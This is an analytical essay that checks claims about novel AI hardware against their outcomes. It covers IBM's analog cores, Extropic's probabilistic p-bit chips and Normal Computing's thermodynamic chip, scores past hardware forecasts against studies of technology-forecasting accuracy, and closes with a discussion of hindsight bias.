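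IBM has also described the goal as a 2.5-fold improvement every year, which doesn't match a thousandfold in ten years. Improving 2.5-fold a year for ten years gives about 9,500-fold, while doubling every year gives 1,024-fold. At 2.5-fold a year, IBM would have reached a thousandfold in seven and a half years, in August 2026. The thousandfold is the better target to judge because it is the lower of the two and the one IBM announced.

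Even doubling every year is far faster than the industry's usual pace. Epoch AI reports that leading chips become 1.3 to 1.4 times as efficient each year, which compounds to 14 to 29 times in a decade.

Khare did not define "performance efficiency" or name a starting point. Operations per joule is the natural metric, and Nvidia's V100, the leading GPU for AI in early 2019, is a reasonable baseline. It performs about 0.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, so a thousandfold improvement would be 400 trillion. That exceeds Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for digital chips at 16 bits, which is 290 trillion. Their estimate for 4-bit numbers is 4,700 trillion, so IBM's plan depended on either shorter numbers or a different way of calculating.

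### Multiplying with a resistor

An analog core stores each weight as a conductance, which is the inverse of a resistance. The current through a resistor is the voltage times the conductance, so applying an input as a voltage multiplies it by the weight. Where several resistors feed the same wire, their currents add:

I = G₁ × V₁ + G₂ × V₂ + ...

With conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens and voltages of 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the wire carries 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 microamps. Since a conductance can't be negative, designers usually store each weight in two cells and subtract one current from the other. A grid of 256 by 256 weights does 65,536 multiplications at once without moving the weights out of memory.

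Memristors could serve as the resistors, but IBM mostly uses phase-change cells, which work on the same principle as 3D XPoint. These cells cause two kinds of error. The first is noise, because a cell rarely ends up at exactly the intended conductance and the current through it fluctuates. Developers partly compensate by adding noise during training, so that the network learns to tolerate it.

The second is drift, a slow fall in conductance after programming. It roughly follows

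G(t) = G₀ × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

where G₀ is the conductance at time t₀ and ν is typically around 0.05. Between one minute and one year after programming, a cell with that ν loses almost half its conductance. If every cell lost the same share, the chip could correct for it by scaling up all its outputs. But a cell with a ν of 0.04 keeps 59% and one with a ν of 0.06 keeps 45%, so two weights that started out equal end up 30% apart.

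Analog cores need converters, as optical processors do, but their weights stay in place, so they can do more multiplications per conversion. A 256-by-256 grid converts 256 inputs and 256 outputs, which gives 128 multiplications per conversion even if it uses each weight only once. The drawback is chip area, since one of GPT-3's large matrices would fill 9,216 such grids.

### What IBM has built so far

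IBM now sells its digital cores in the Spyre accelerator, a card that went on sale for its mainframes in October 2025 and later for its Power servers. Banks can use the card in mainframes to check payments for fraud. IBM rates it at more than 300 trillion operations a second on 75 watts, presumably with low-precision numbers.

The analog cores are still research chips, and there is no sign that IBM has put one on sale. In 2023 IBM published a chip with 35 million phase-change cells that performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. Five of these chips together held a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights and came close to the software version's accuracy.

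| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per joule | Multiple of V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100, 16-bit | 2017 | 0.4 | 1 |
| IBM analog research chip | 2023 | 12.4 | 31 |
| Nvidia B200, 8-bit | 2024 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Nvidia B200, 4-bit | 2024 | 9 | 22 |
| IBM Spyre | 2025 | 4 | 10 |
| IBM's target | 2029 | 400 | 1,000 |

These figures come from the manufacturers and use different precisions, so the comparison is rough. It also depends on which chip is the starting point. Nvidia's T4, a 2018 card for running trained networks, performs 1.9 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, and Spyre is only about twice as efficient.

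The best evidence for IBM's claim is its NorthPole chip, which IBM says ran a small language model 70 times as efficiently as leading GPUs at the same delay. On paper, the A100 is about twice as energy-efficient as the V100 and the H100 about 3.5 times, so a chip 70 times as efficient as one of them would be roughly 140 to 250 times as efficient as the V100. That would be a large gain, but it applies only to small models that have to answer very quickly.

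IBM's claim would fairly count as met if, by February 2029, the company sells a system that runs a 2019 network such as BERT with no loss of accuracy and gives 1,000 times as many answers per joule as a V100 server. To get there, Spyre would have to improve about a hundredfold in a little over two years. By that standard, IBM is on course to miss its target unless it can bring to market an analog core about 30 times better than its 2023 chip.

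Khare attributed the promised gain to IBM's cores. A looser reading would also count better AI models. The price of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year, and at that rate it falls a thousandfold in less than three years. But most of that fall came from other companies' software.

### Mythic's analog chips

Mythic, an American startup founded in 2012, tried to sell analog computing before IBM did. Its chips store weights in flash memory cells, whose trapped charge controls how much current passes. In 2021 it introduced a chip rated at up to 25 trillion operations a second on about 3 watts. That is roughly 8 trillion operations per joule, about five times the A100's 8-bit rating, and Mythic used a much older manufacturing process.

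The efficiency didn't bring in enough customers. Mythic had raised about $165 million, but it ran out of money in late 2022. Investors rescued it with $13 million in 2023, and in December 2025 it raised another $125 million while advertising a hundredfold energy advantage over GPUs. Its history shows that analog chips can work outside a laboratory. It is weaker evidence about large AI models, because Mythic designed the 2021 chip for cameras and similar devices, and the chip could hold only about 80 million weights.

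### How a chip can calculate with noise

Extropic's chips use the noise that analog designers try to suppress. Their basic part is the p-bit, or probabilistic bit, a circuit whose output voltage moves randomly between a high and a low level. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) explains that a control voltage sets how much time the p-bit spends at each level, so reading it is like flipping a coin with adjustable odds.

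The p-bits become useful when each one's odds depend on its neighbours. Let each p-bit have the value +1 or −1. It adds up its neighbours' values, each multiplied by the strength of the connection, and includes a bias of its own. If the total is S, then

probability of +1 = 1/(1 + e^(−2βS))

where β sets how strongly the neighbours count. Suppose β is 1, the bias is zero, and the neighbours +1, +1 and −1 have connections of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Then S is 1.0 and the p-bit takes the value +1 with a probability of 88%. The chip colours its p-bits like a chessboard and updates all the black ones, then all the white ones, over and over. This procedure is called Gibbs sampling.

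After enough rounds, the chip visits each arrangement of values with a probability proportional to e^(−E), where E is the arrangement's energy. The formula for E is almost the same as in D-Wave's annealers, but Extropic's chip is supposed to produce a varied sample in which low-energy arrangements are common, rather than find the single best one. Training adjusts the connections until the common arrangements look like the training images.

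Guillaume Verdon, Extropic's founder, argues in Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool* that AI suits such a device because it "is all about shaping probability distributions". A language model does pick each token with a random draw, but it does billions of multiplications to work out the odds for that one draw. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) accepts that today's methods sample as little as possible, and says this is because they developed alongside GPUs. The company is therefore betting on new algorithms as well as new hardware.

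### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

The figure comes from Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*. They first had to keep the sampler from getting stuck, a problem that had held back earlier machines of this kind. A model trained on pictures of dogs and aeroplanes has two regions of low energy with a high barrier between them, because almost no picture is half dog and half aeroplane. A sampler that changes a few values at a time can get stuck on one side for a very long time.

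They borrowed an idea from diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, which start with random noise and remove it in steps. They chained up to eight small networks of p-bits, each of which removes only part of the noise. Since each network starts from a partly finished picture, it has no high barriers to cross.

The test used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, with every pixel reduced to black or white. The energy for one new picture is approximately

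E = T × K × N × e

where T is the number of steps, K the number of sampling rounds per step, N the number of p-bits in each network and e the energy of one p-bit update. With T = 8, K = 250, N = 4,900 and e = 2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules), the result is about 20 nanojoules.

Only a small part of that estimate rests on measurement. Jelinčič and colleagues built the random-bit circuit and measured its energy use at about 0.35 femtojoules per bit. They calculated the rest of the 2 femtojoules, which is used to set the odds, keep time and send values to neighbours. The pictures came from a GPU that simulated the chip. The researchers expect a real device to use more energy than the model predicts, but usually by less than a factor of ten. A working chip could therefore be closer to 1,000 times more energy-efficient than the GPU, even if the paper contains no mistakes.

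The ratio also depends on how much energy the GPU used. The GPU, an Nvidia A100, ran three standard kinds of image generator: a variational autoencoder (VAE), which turns random numbers into a picture in one pass; a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by trying to fool a second network; and a diffusion model. The VAE used between 0.06 and 2.5 millijoules per picture, depending on picture quality. Dividing those figures by 20 nanojoules gives ratios from 3,000 to 125,000, so 10,000 is roughly right only for a particular picture quality.

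The GPU could probably use less energy. To estimate its energy use, Jelinčič and colleagues divided the number of operations by the A100's rating for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 19.5 trillion operations a second. They note that this method underestimates the GPU's actual energy use, and it did in their measurements. But the A100's tensor cores can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 16 times as many for the same power. Small networks seldom get near that rate, so the saving would probably be less than 16-fold, but engineers who wanted to make millions of such pictures would look for whatever saving they could get.

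A second experiment, which used the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, is the most informative for larger tasks. P-bits take only two values and can't represent colour photographs well, so Jelinčič and colleagues added a conventional neural network that translates between colours and bits. The combination matched a GAN whose network was ten times as large as the added one, and they estimate that it would use about a tenth of the energy. Amdahl's law explains why the saving drops from 10,000-fold to tenfold. If a tenth of the original work still has to run on a GPU, the saving can't exceed tenfold, however little energy the p-bits use.

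They called this a naive first attempt and expect better ones. They also found that enlarging the p-bit networks without adding connections could make the pictures worse, and warned that a layout that is easy to wire may not suit every kind of data.

### Extropic's estimate for language models

In September 2026 Extropic published an estimate for a task closer to commercial AI. *Z1T* (2026) describes a small language model designed for Extropic's next chip, Z1. The p-bits multiply by averaging many random draws, and an FPGA, a reconfigurable digital chip, does the steps they can't.

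The estimated energy is 295 nanojoules per token, and the FPGA accounts for 97% of it. Extropic compares this with an H100 running the same network. The saving is 139-fold if the H100 reaches 10% of its peak speed and 14-fold if it reaches 100%. The company believes a chip designed for such models could bring the saving close to 1,000-fold by taking over the FPGA's work.

One assumption favours the GPU. Extropic assumes the H100 uses 0.177 picojoules per operation and labels this a 32-bit figure, but it matches the chip's fastest advertised 8-bit mode. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 would need about four times as much energy per operation.

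Two other choices favour Z1 more strongly. Each output in the network uses only 4 of 512 possible inputs, because Z1's p-bits have few connections. The H100 in the comparison also multiplies the zeros that stand for the missing connections, so it does up to 128 times as much arithmetic in those layers as the network needs. A GPU owner would instead choose a smaller, fully connected network of the same quality. Extropic's best models so far also predict text less well than the smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019. They were about as uncertain about the next token as if choosing among 74 equally likely ones, compared with 30 for GPT-2. Extropic projects that closing the gap would take nearly 50 times as much training computation as its largest run.

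The comparison also leaves out the last step, the readout, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary. This omission affects the comparison even though it applies to both sides. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the readout needs about 26 million weights (50,257 × 512), while the rest of the network has fewer than 12 million. At Extropic's figure for a fully used H100, the readout takes 9.1 microjoules and everything else takes 4.1.

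| Who does the work | Energy per token, microjoules |
|---|---|
| H100 does everything, at full speed | 13.2 |
| Z1 and FPGA, with the readout on an H100 at full speed | 9.4 |
| H100 does everything, at 10% of full speed | 132 |
| Z1 and FPGA do everything | 136 |

The last row is Extropic's own figure, and the others follow from its assumptions. Including the readout shrinks the saving from 14-fold to 1.4-fold if an H100 does the readout, and eliminates it if the FPGA does. The readout has this large an effect partly because the model is small. In the largest version of GPT-2, the readout has only about 5% of the weights, which would allow a saving of up to about 19-fold.

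### From X0 to Z1

Extropic's first chip, X0, came out of the laboratory in 2025. It contains a few kinds of random circuit, and Extropic's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) calls it too small to be commercially useful. As intended, the chip showed that ordinary transistors could make well-behaved p-bits. Earlier designs had used magnetic parts that are hard to manufacture. The company has shipped dozens of test systems to researchers and startups.

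According to the article on X0, one coin flip by a p-bit takes 10,000 times less energy than a single floating-point addition. That may well be true, but a coin flip and an addition are different operations, and a model may need far more of one than of the other. The figure is unrelated to the 10,000-fold saving on pictures, though readers can easily take one as confirming the other.

In October 2025 Extropic said its next chip, Z1, would have hundreds of thousands of sampling cells. The following summer Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced that Z1 had "taped out", meaning the finished design had gone to the factory. The design has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 others, and should draw less than one watt. It matches the promised size, but Extropic has not published measurements from a working Z1.

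Extropic plans to give customers early access in 2027 and to build a cluster with a billion p-bits the same year, which would take about 3,700 chips. Its wording has also changed. In 2025 it said its method "could be" 10,000 times more efficient, and in 2026 it said the method "can deliver up to" that gain for "the right workloads".

There are fairly strong reasons to expect Extropic to deliver something. It needs no new materials, and its chips don't need the most advanced factories, where AI companies compete for capacity. In July Extropic (2026) reported that two versions of X0, made at two different factories, had worked. It also announced a non-binding letter of intent from the US Commerce Department for up to $75 million. HP never got that far with memristors. But TrueNorth also used ordinary transistors and worked as designed, and still found hardly any customers.

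### Normal Computing's CN101

A second startup, Normal Computing, is testing a related idea with a different circuit. Its CN101 chip is meant to draw random samples and solve systems of equations, and the company advertises that it uses up to 1,000 times less energy on selected tasks.

To invert a single number a, the chip gives a noisy voltage x the energy ½ × a × x². A larger a makes the energy rise faster away from zero, so the voltage stays closer to zero. In suitable units, the voltage's variance, the average of x², is exactly 1/a. To invert 4, for example, the chip sets a to 4, lets the voltage fluctuate and measures a variance of about 0.25. With many connected voltages, the same method inverts a whole matrix.

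The drawback is that accurate answers take many readings. With n independent readings, the measured variance has a typical relative error of √(2/n), so an answer good to 1% takes 20,000 readings and one good to 0.1% takes two million. A digital chip needs much less extra work to add digits. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026) derives general limits on the tradeoff between energy, time and accuracy. It shows that the ideal way to run such a computer requires knowing the answer in advance, and proposes near-ideal methods that don't. The paper describes the energy advantage as something researchers have "hypothesized", even though two of the team work at Normal.

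Normal sent CN101 to the factory in June 2025, and the chip passed its first test that August. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from ARIA, the British government agency that helps fund the work, calls this an early signal and says it is unclear how far the approach can scale. Normal promised a second chip, CN201, for 2026 and a third for late 2027 or early 2028. Normal Computing's *Normal ASICs* still describes benchmarking CN101 as a future step.

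### What would count as success for Z1

Extropic's claim has no deadline, but the planned release of Z1 provides a natural one. By the end of 2027, an outside group with early access could measure the electricity a complete Z1 card uses per Fashion-MNIST picture, including its conventional chips, and compare that with what the best program on a current GPU uses to make pictures of the same quality. A 10,000-fold reduction would fully meet the claim, while a 1,000-fold reduction would fall short but still be an extraordinary result for such a new technology.

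Z1 should be compared with digital chips that imitate p-bits as well as with the GPU. UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a machine that does this with 18 networked chips. If that machine came close to Z1's efficiency, most of the gain over the GPU would come from the algorithm and the layout, and thermal noise would matter much less.

A second test has to involve useful work, because nobody pays for tiny black-and-white pictures of clothes. A tenfold saving for a whole system on a task that customers already run, such as generating full-size images, would be worth far more to Extropic than a 10,000-fold saving on Fashion-MNIST.

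## What the cases have in common, and how often such forecasts come true

The deadlines for most of the dated forecasts described so far have passed, though IBM and Extropic may still turn out to be right. The table lists each promise once, under its first date, so it omits HP's later dates for memristor memory and Intel's revised date of 2019 for Nervana's first commercial chip, which Intel met. It also omits forecasts without a deadline, such as Luminous's claim that its chip would replace 3,000 TPU boards.

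| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Multiple | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell: a $1 million computer for $8,000 | 1975 | 1997 | 125 (price) | price fell as predicted | met |
| Chipmakers: 8-gigabyte memory chips | 1994 | 2010 | – | half a gigabyte at most | missed |
| Yu: a billion transistors | 1996 | 2011 | – | well before 2011 | met |
| Yu: 10 GHz | 1996 | 2011 | – | under 6 GHz even in 2022 | missed |
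| Chipmakers: 11.5 GHz | 2001 | 2010 | – | about a third of that | missed |
| Chipmakers: leakage dominates power use | early 2000s | 2010 | – | switching still dominated | missed |
| HP: memristor rival to flash | 2010 | 2013 | 100 (speed) | never on sale | missed |
| HP: 100-terabyte memristor drive | 2013 | 2018 | – | Nimbus Data used flash | met by someone else |
| HP: The Machine | 2014 | 2020 | 6 (speed) | prototypes with DRAM | missed |
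| HP: prototype of The Machine | 2015 | June 2016 | – | November 2016 | met late |
| Intel and Micron: 3D XPoint | 2015 | 2016 | 1,000 (speed) | 2017, about 10 times | met late |
| Modha: human-scale brain simulation | 2009 | 2019 | – | far slower than real time | missed |
| Markram: a human brain | 2009 | 2019 | – | never built | missed |
| Rose: about 1,000 qubits, by yearly doubling | 2003 | 2013 | – | 2015 | met late |
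| Jurvetson: D-Wave beats all computers combined | 2012 | 2015 | – | did not generally beat one | missed |
| Optalysys: prototype | 2014 | January 2015 | – | shown in 2015 | met |
| Optalysys: 9 petaflops | 2014 | 2017 | – | no product | missed |
| Optalysys: 17.1 exaflops | 2014 | 2020 | 500 (speed) | no product | missed |
| Optalysys: optical encryption chip | 2022 | 2025 | 500 (speed) | digital server instead | missed |
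| Lightmatter: Envise | 2021 | about 2021 | 7 (efficiency) | not on general sale | missed |
| Luminous: AI supercomputer | 2022 | 2024 | 100 to 1,000 (model size) | no system | missed |
| Nervana: training chip | 2016 | 2017 | 10 (speed) | Nvidia and Google got there first | met by someone else |
| Intel: faster training | 2016 | 2020 | 100 (speed) | at most 44, by others | missed |
| Bell and Gray: more powerful computers | 1997 | 2047 | 100,000 | – | still open |
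| Rose: quantum computers help create AI | 2013 | 2029 | – | – | still open |
| IBM: more efficient AI hardware | 2019 | 2029 | 1,000 | – | still open |
| Normal Computing: second chip | 2025 | 2026 | – | – | still open |
| Extropic: a billion p-bits | 2026 | 2027 | – | – | still open |
| Q.ANT: commercial optical systems | 2026 | 2027 | – | – | still open |

Deadlines have passed for 23 of these forecasts. The forecasters themselves fulfilled three on time and three late, other companies fulfilled two, and 15 failed. Promoters of new approaches (HP through Luminous in the table) made 15 of the 23, and only one of theirs, Optalysys's prototype, arrived on time. It is counted as on time, despite some doubt, because the company showed it in the promised year.

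### Why 3 in 23 is not a base rate

The forecasts in the table are too few, and too dependent on one another, to show that 13% of hardware forecasts come true. HP and Optalysys made eight of the 15 about new approaches, and several of HP's failed because it could not manufacture memristors.

The sample also over-represents failures, because journalists write most about spectacular claims, which are the hardest to fulfil. A company that promises a chip 20% faster next year and delivers it gets much less attention. Most of these forecasters were selling something. An ambitious date helps a startup raise money immediately, while any penalty for missing it comes later. Optalysys, for example, kept finding investors after missing its targets.

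Some selection effects make forecasts look more accurate than they were. Startups that fail quietly leave few records, and companies tend to reveal internal goals, such as Google's tenfold target for the TPU, only after reaching them. The opposite bias, from the attention that spectacular claims attract, is probably stronger, but nobody has measured either effect.

### How the forecasts went wrong

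Late delivery is the easiest error to see, but other errors were often more serious. Intel's 3D XPoint drives were only a few months late, but most of the memory's speed advantage was lost in a complete drive. Extropic's estimated advantage similarly shrinks from 10,000-fold for p-bits alone to tenfold when a conventional network does part of the work.

Competitors also improved. Lightmatter compared its planned server with Nvidia's A100, but Nvidia had released two newer generations by the time Lightmatter published results for a working processor. These errors multiply. A device that is 1,000 times faster on its own may make a whole machine only ten times faster, and five years of progress in conventional chips can then cut that advantage to about twofold.

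Other forecasters predicted the size of a machine and assumed that its speed would follow. D-Wave nearly kept up with the predicted number of qubits for a decade, and IBM simulated almost as many synapses as it had forecast, but neither achieved the expected speed. A company can decide to build more qubits or neurons, but it has much less control over whether they will outperform someone else's software.

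Several projects later succeeded at something other than what was forecast. Lightmatter now sells optical links, Cerebras grew by selling inference instead of training, and D-Wave's strongest results are in simulating magnets. Investors may be satisfied with that, but anyone who planned around the forecast still lacks the promised hardware. These successes can also make the original forecasts look better than they were.

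### What the successful forecasts shared

Bell and Yu extended trends that had been steady for years, and neither man's forecast depended on a particular new device succeeding. Bell's price forecast would have come true whichever company built the computer. The hardware projects that finished on time, or nearly so, already had most of what they needed. Intel and Micron had a factory for 3D XPoint, and HP's prototype used ordinary DRAM.

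Yu's other forecast shows that a steady trend is good evidence only as long as the physical conditions behind it last. Like transistor counts, clock speeds had risen for decades, until voltages stopped falling.

Access to a factory doesn't guarantee that a chip will arrive on time. Nervana's chips used ordinary transistors, but the first commercial one was still two years late. Some unfamiliar devices do succeed. Panasonic was mass-producing resistive memory by the end of 2013, though each chip needed only a small amount of it.

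### What larger studies found

Researchers have graded much larger collections of forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether accuracy depended on nine attributes of a forecast. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and panels of experts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

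*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports this study's hit rates, which were about 38% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a ten-year forecast made in 2000, that means any time from 2007 to 2013. Because some late events count as successes and some early ones don't, the 38% is not the share of events that happened by the predicted year.

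The rule also counts a forecast as correct regardless of who delivered the result or how large the advantage was. Under it, three or four of the 15 forecasts about new approaches (20% to 27%) would count as correct: 3D XPoint, Rose's qubits, the 100-terabyte drive and possibly Optalysys's prototype. If the true rate were 38%, a sample of 15 would still have so few successes 12% to 27% of the time, so the table doesn't show that these forecasts were worse than average.

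Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time an event would take as often as they underestimated it, but none of the new devices in the table came early. One would expect this from people with a reason to promise early dates, and it suggests that the 38% figure is too high for sellers' claims.

Even in large studies, researchers can grade only the forecasts they can check. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related project for the US Department of Defense. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, but verified only 1,055.

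Two studies report much higher scores for computing. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, examined 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" to arrive by 2000. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale and judged fewer than half correct overall, but about 80% correct in computing and communications. No other field did better than 50%. Albright suggested that computing was easier to predict because its costs and capabilities were already following steady trends when the list came out in 1967.

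Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, estimates that about 45% of all the book's forecasts came true, and argues from its wording that Kahn and Wiener expected 90% to 95% to do so. If so, they were extremely overconfident, even though their record in computing looks good.

Kott and Perconti assessed 81 predictions of what military technology would be like in 2020, taken from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel. Four to ten senior US Army scientists scored each prediction from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The mean score was 0.76, and 66 predictions, or 81%, were at least half right. Predictions about sensing and information technologies averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

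That is far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for horizons of more than ten years. The horizons in the two studies barely overlap, because these forecasts looked at least 20 years ahead and Fye and colleagues excluded anything longer than 20 years. But much of the gap probably comes from Kott and Perconti's lenient standard of success. They counted a statement as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a tested system, offered one for sale or was using one experimentally. By that standard, HP's forecast of memristor memory would count as true because of Panasonic's microcontrollers. Kott and Perconti were harsher in other ways, since they ignored the forecasters' caveats and graded the forecasts two years before the deadline. But they did not penalise forecasters for technologies they had failed to foresee.

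The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy is sceptical about all these studies. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that most of the forecasts are vague and give no probabilities, and that there is usually no simple method to compare them with. A forecaster can score 80% by predicting what everyone already expects. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of at least 400 more long-term forecasts, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, but warns against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because the study treated every statement as a prediction of when something would first happen.

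### Why a field can advance while most candidates fail

Even if the 80% figure is right, it does not apply to a claim that one named device will win by a given date. One of the best-rated forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list was cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". That forecast would have come true whichever of these worked best, but the founder of a laser company can't leave the choice of technology open.

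Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of five competing devices will replace the current technology by a certain date, and that only one can win. The devices' individual chances then add up to 80%, so they average 16%. A good analyst may be able to identify a device with a better chance, but the five companies can't all be right if each claims 80% for its own.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks takes this into account in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, where he expects several candidates for a new kind of neural computation by 2036 but no clear winner.

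Funk (2017), *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, provides the closest thing to a base rate for named technologies. Funk looked up the sales of 40 technologies that MIT Technology Review had picked between 2001 and 2005 as likely to have a profound economic impact soon. Seven were too vague to assess. Of the other 33, only four had markets above $10 billion, mostly by 2015, and 14 had markets below $100 million. Universal memory, the combination of DRAM's speed and flash's permanence that HP wanted from memristors, was in the lowest group.

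Even the count of four successes is somewhat generous, because Funk counted the magazine's "data mining" as the much broader market for "big data". The magazine also missed eight technologies that passed $10 billion, including smartphones and cloud computing. Funk attributes most of the winners to steady improvements in electronic components and the internet. Ordinary silicon therefore helped create the large new markets, while the markets for several of the novel devices on the list stayed small.

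Market size is a harsh standard for judging these forecasts, and ten years may be too short a period to judge them over. Silicon photonics, the use of light on silicon chips, had sales of between $100 million and $1 billion in Funk's data. It would probably rank higher now that AI data centres buy optical links.

### A cautious survey, scored

Careful academics should do better if vagueness and sales talk caused most of the failures. Ungerer, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing*, surveyed hardware that might change supercomputers between 2023 and 2030. They called it a "vision" instead of a roadmap because the timing was so hard to predict. The table scores nine statements in the survey that include dates. Some are the researchers' own, and others repeat industry roadmaps or company announcements.

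| Statement | Date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon reaches the "4/3 nm" generation | 2024 | 3-nanometre production began in 2022 | met early |
| DRAM chips reach a limit of 32 gigabits | 2024 | chips of that size appeared around then | right about the size |
| Stacked chips widely used, with caches first | 2022 | AMD sold processors with stacked caches | partly met |
| At least one US exascale computer | 2021–2022 | Frontier, in 2022 | met |
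| A few hundred qubits | 2027–2032 | IBM had 433 in 2022 | met early |
| Optics built into chips | about 2025 | optics beside the chip in a few products | missed |
| Everspin sells 256-megabit magnetic memory | 2017 | shipped, for a small market | met |
| Nantero and Fujitsu sell nanotube memory | 2018 | no product that year | missed |
| 3D XPoint could become the main alternative to DRAM | 2027 | Intel began closing the business in 2022 | almost certain to miss |

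The first six statements concern a whole field, and only the one about optics clearly failed. The last three each name a device, and only the one about Everspin's chips came true. That was also the easiest prediction to make, because the survey appeared in August 2017 and the chips were due that year. These results fit the argument that it is easier to predict how a field will do than which device will succeed, but nine statements chosen because they were easy to check can't prove it.

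The statement about qubits is also a qualified success. It came from a passage about algorithms that might run on a few hundred qubits, and having that many qubits does not guarantee that the algorithms will be useful.

The survey discussed at least five new memory technologies and predicted that something would supersede flash, but said it was unclear which technology would prevail. So far none has replaced flash, whose makers kept improving it by stacking more layers of cells.

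The researchers were less careful with companies' claims than with dates. They cited HP's The Machine as an "exemplary project" nine months after HPE made clear that it would not sell the complete system. They also described Optalysys's method as extremely energy-efficient compared with traditional computers.

### Ranges for three kinds of claim

The evidence supports only wide ranges for how often such forecasts come true, and these depend heavily on what the forecaster promises. The ranges below apply when a company makes a claim about its own new kind of hardware and sets a deadline of ten years or less.

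| Claim | Chance of coming true by the deadline |
|---|---|
| A working prototype | 40% to 70% |
| A product on sale with roughly the promised advantage | 5% to 25% |
| Wide use | 1% to 10% |

The range for prototypes rests mostly on judgement. Optalysys delivered one in the promised year, HP was five months late, and D-Wave took two years longer than predicted to reach about 1,000 qubits. The high scores in Kott and Perconti's study also suggest that working systems appear fairly reliably when any country or company can supply them. Predictions that a single company will deliver one by a fixed date should come true less often.

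For products, the table of cases gives an approximate upper limit. Nine of the forecasts about new approaches promised something for sale, and none of the forecasters delivered it by the deadline with the promised advantage. If each had an independent chance p of success, the probability that all nine would fail is

(1 − p)⁹

If the true success rate were above 28%, the chance of all nine forecasts failing would be below 5%, so a rate much higher than 28% would be surprising. But HP and Optalysys made six of the nine, so the forecasts were not independent, and the real limit is higher. Nine failures also can't show whether the rate is 5% or close to zero. A higher range is reasonable for a buyer who would accept a smaller advantage or a few months' delay, because 3D XPoint would then count as a success. A higher range is also reasonable for a digital chip that existing factories can make,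 but the cases include too few dated forecasts about such chips to show how much higher.

The range for wide use is based on Funk's four successes in 33, or 12%. Each was a broad category in which many companies could succeed, so one company's device should have a lower chance. "Wide use" here means a market of billions of dollars. Overtaking GPUs would be much harder.

Someone could collect better evidence without much difficulty by recording every dated claim that hardware startups make in one year, including the dull ones, and checking them all a decade later. None of the studies described here did this, so new results could easily change any of these ranges by a factor of two.

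## How hindsight changes the memory of what was expected

A dated record of claims would also guard against hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to believe that it was more predictable than it was, or that they predicted it better than they did. A device's failure or success can then seem to have been obvious from the start.

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) says that hindsight can properly inform current and future decisions, but misleads people who use it to judge what someone should have known earlier. HP's failure to sell memristor memory is good evidence that memristors are hard to manufacture, and anyone judging a similar device today should use it. But nobody had that evidence in 2010, so it should not be used to judge what people should have known then.

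### Three forms and their causes

Roese and Vohs separate three forms of the bias, which have partly different causes. The hardware examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Form | Typical thought | Hardware example | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory distortion | "I said it would happen" | An analyst who gave HP a 60% chance remembers giving it 30% | lost memories, new knowledge |
| Inevitability | "It had to happen" | An engineer concludes that no new memory could ever have beaten flash | a neat causal story |
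| Foreseeability | "I knew it would happen" | An investor feels that Nvidia's rise was easy to see coming in 2014 | ease of explanation, self-esteem, a wish for order |

Memory distortion arises when people can't recall their original forecast and have to reconstruct it. By then, learning the outcome has strengthened the memories that fit it. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 100 metres tall and then learns that it is 324. When later asked for the original guess, this person may start from 324, adjust downwards too little and "remember" saying 200.

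Explaining an outcome makes it seem inevitable. People thinking about the future accept that many causes could lead to many results. Looking back, they have only one result to explain, and they tend to settle on one or two causes. "Optane failed because it cost too much" is a good explanation, but people who accept it can easily forget that the price might have fallen if more customers had bought Optane early on. Surprising outcomes can produce an even stronger hindsight bias if people find an explanation that removes the surprise.

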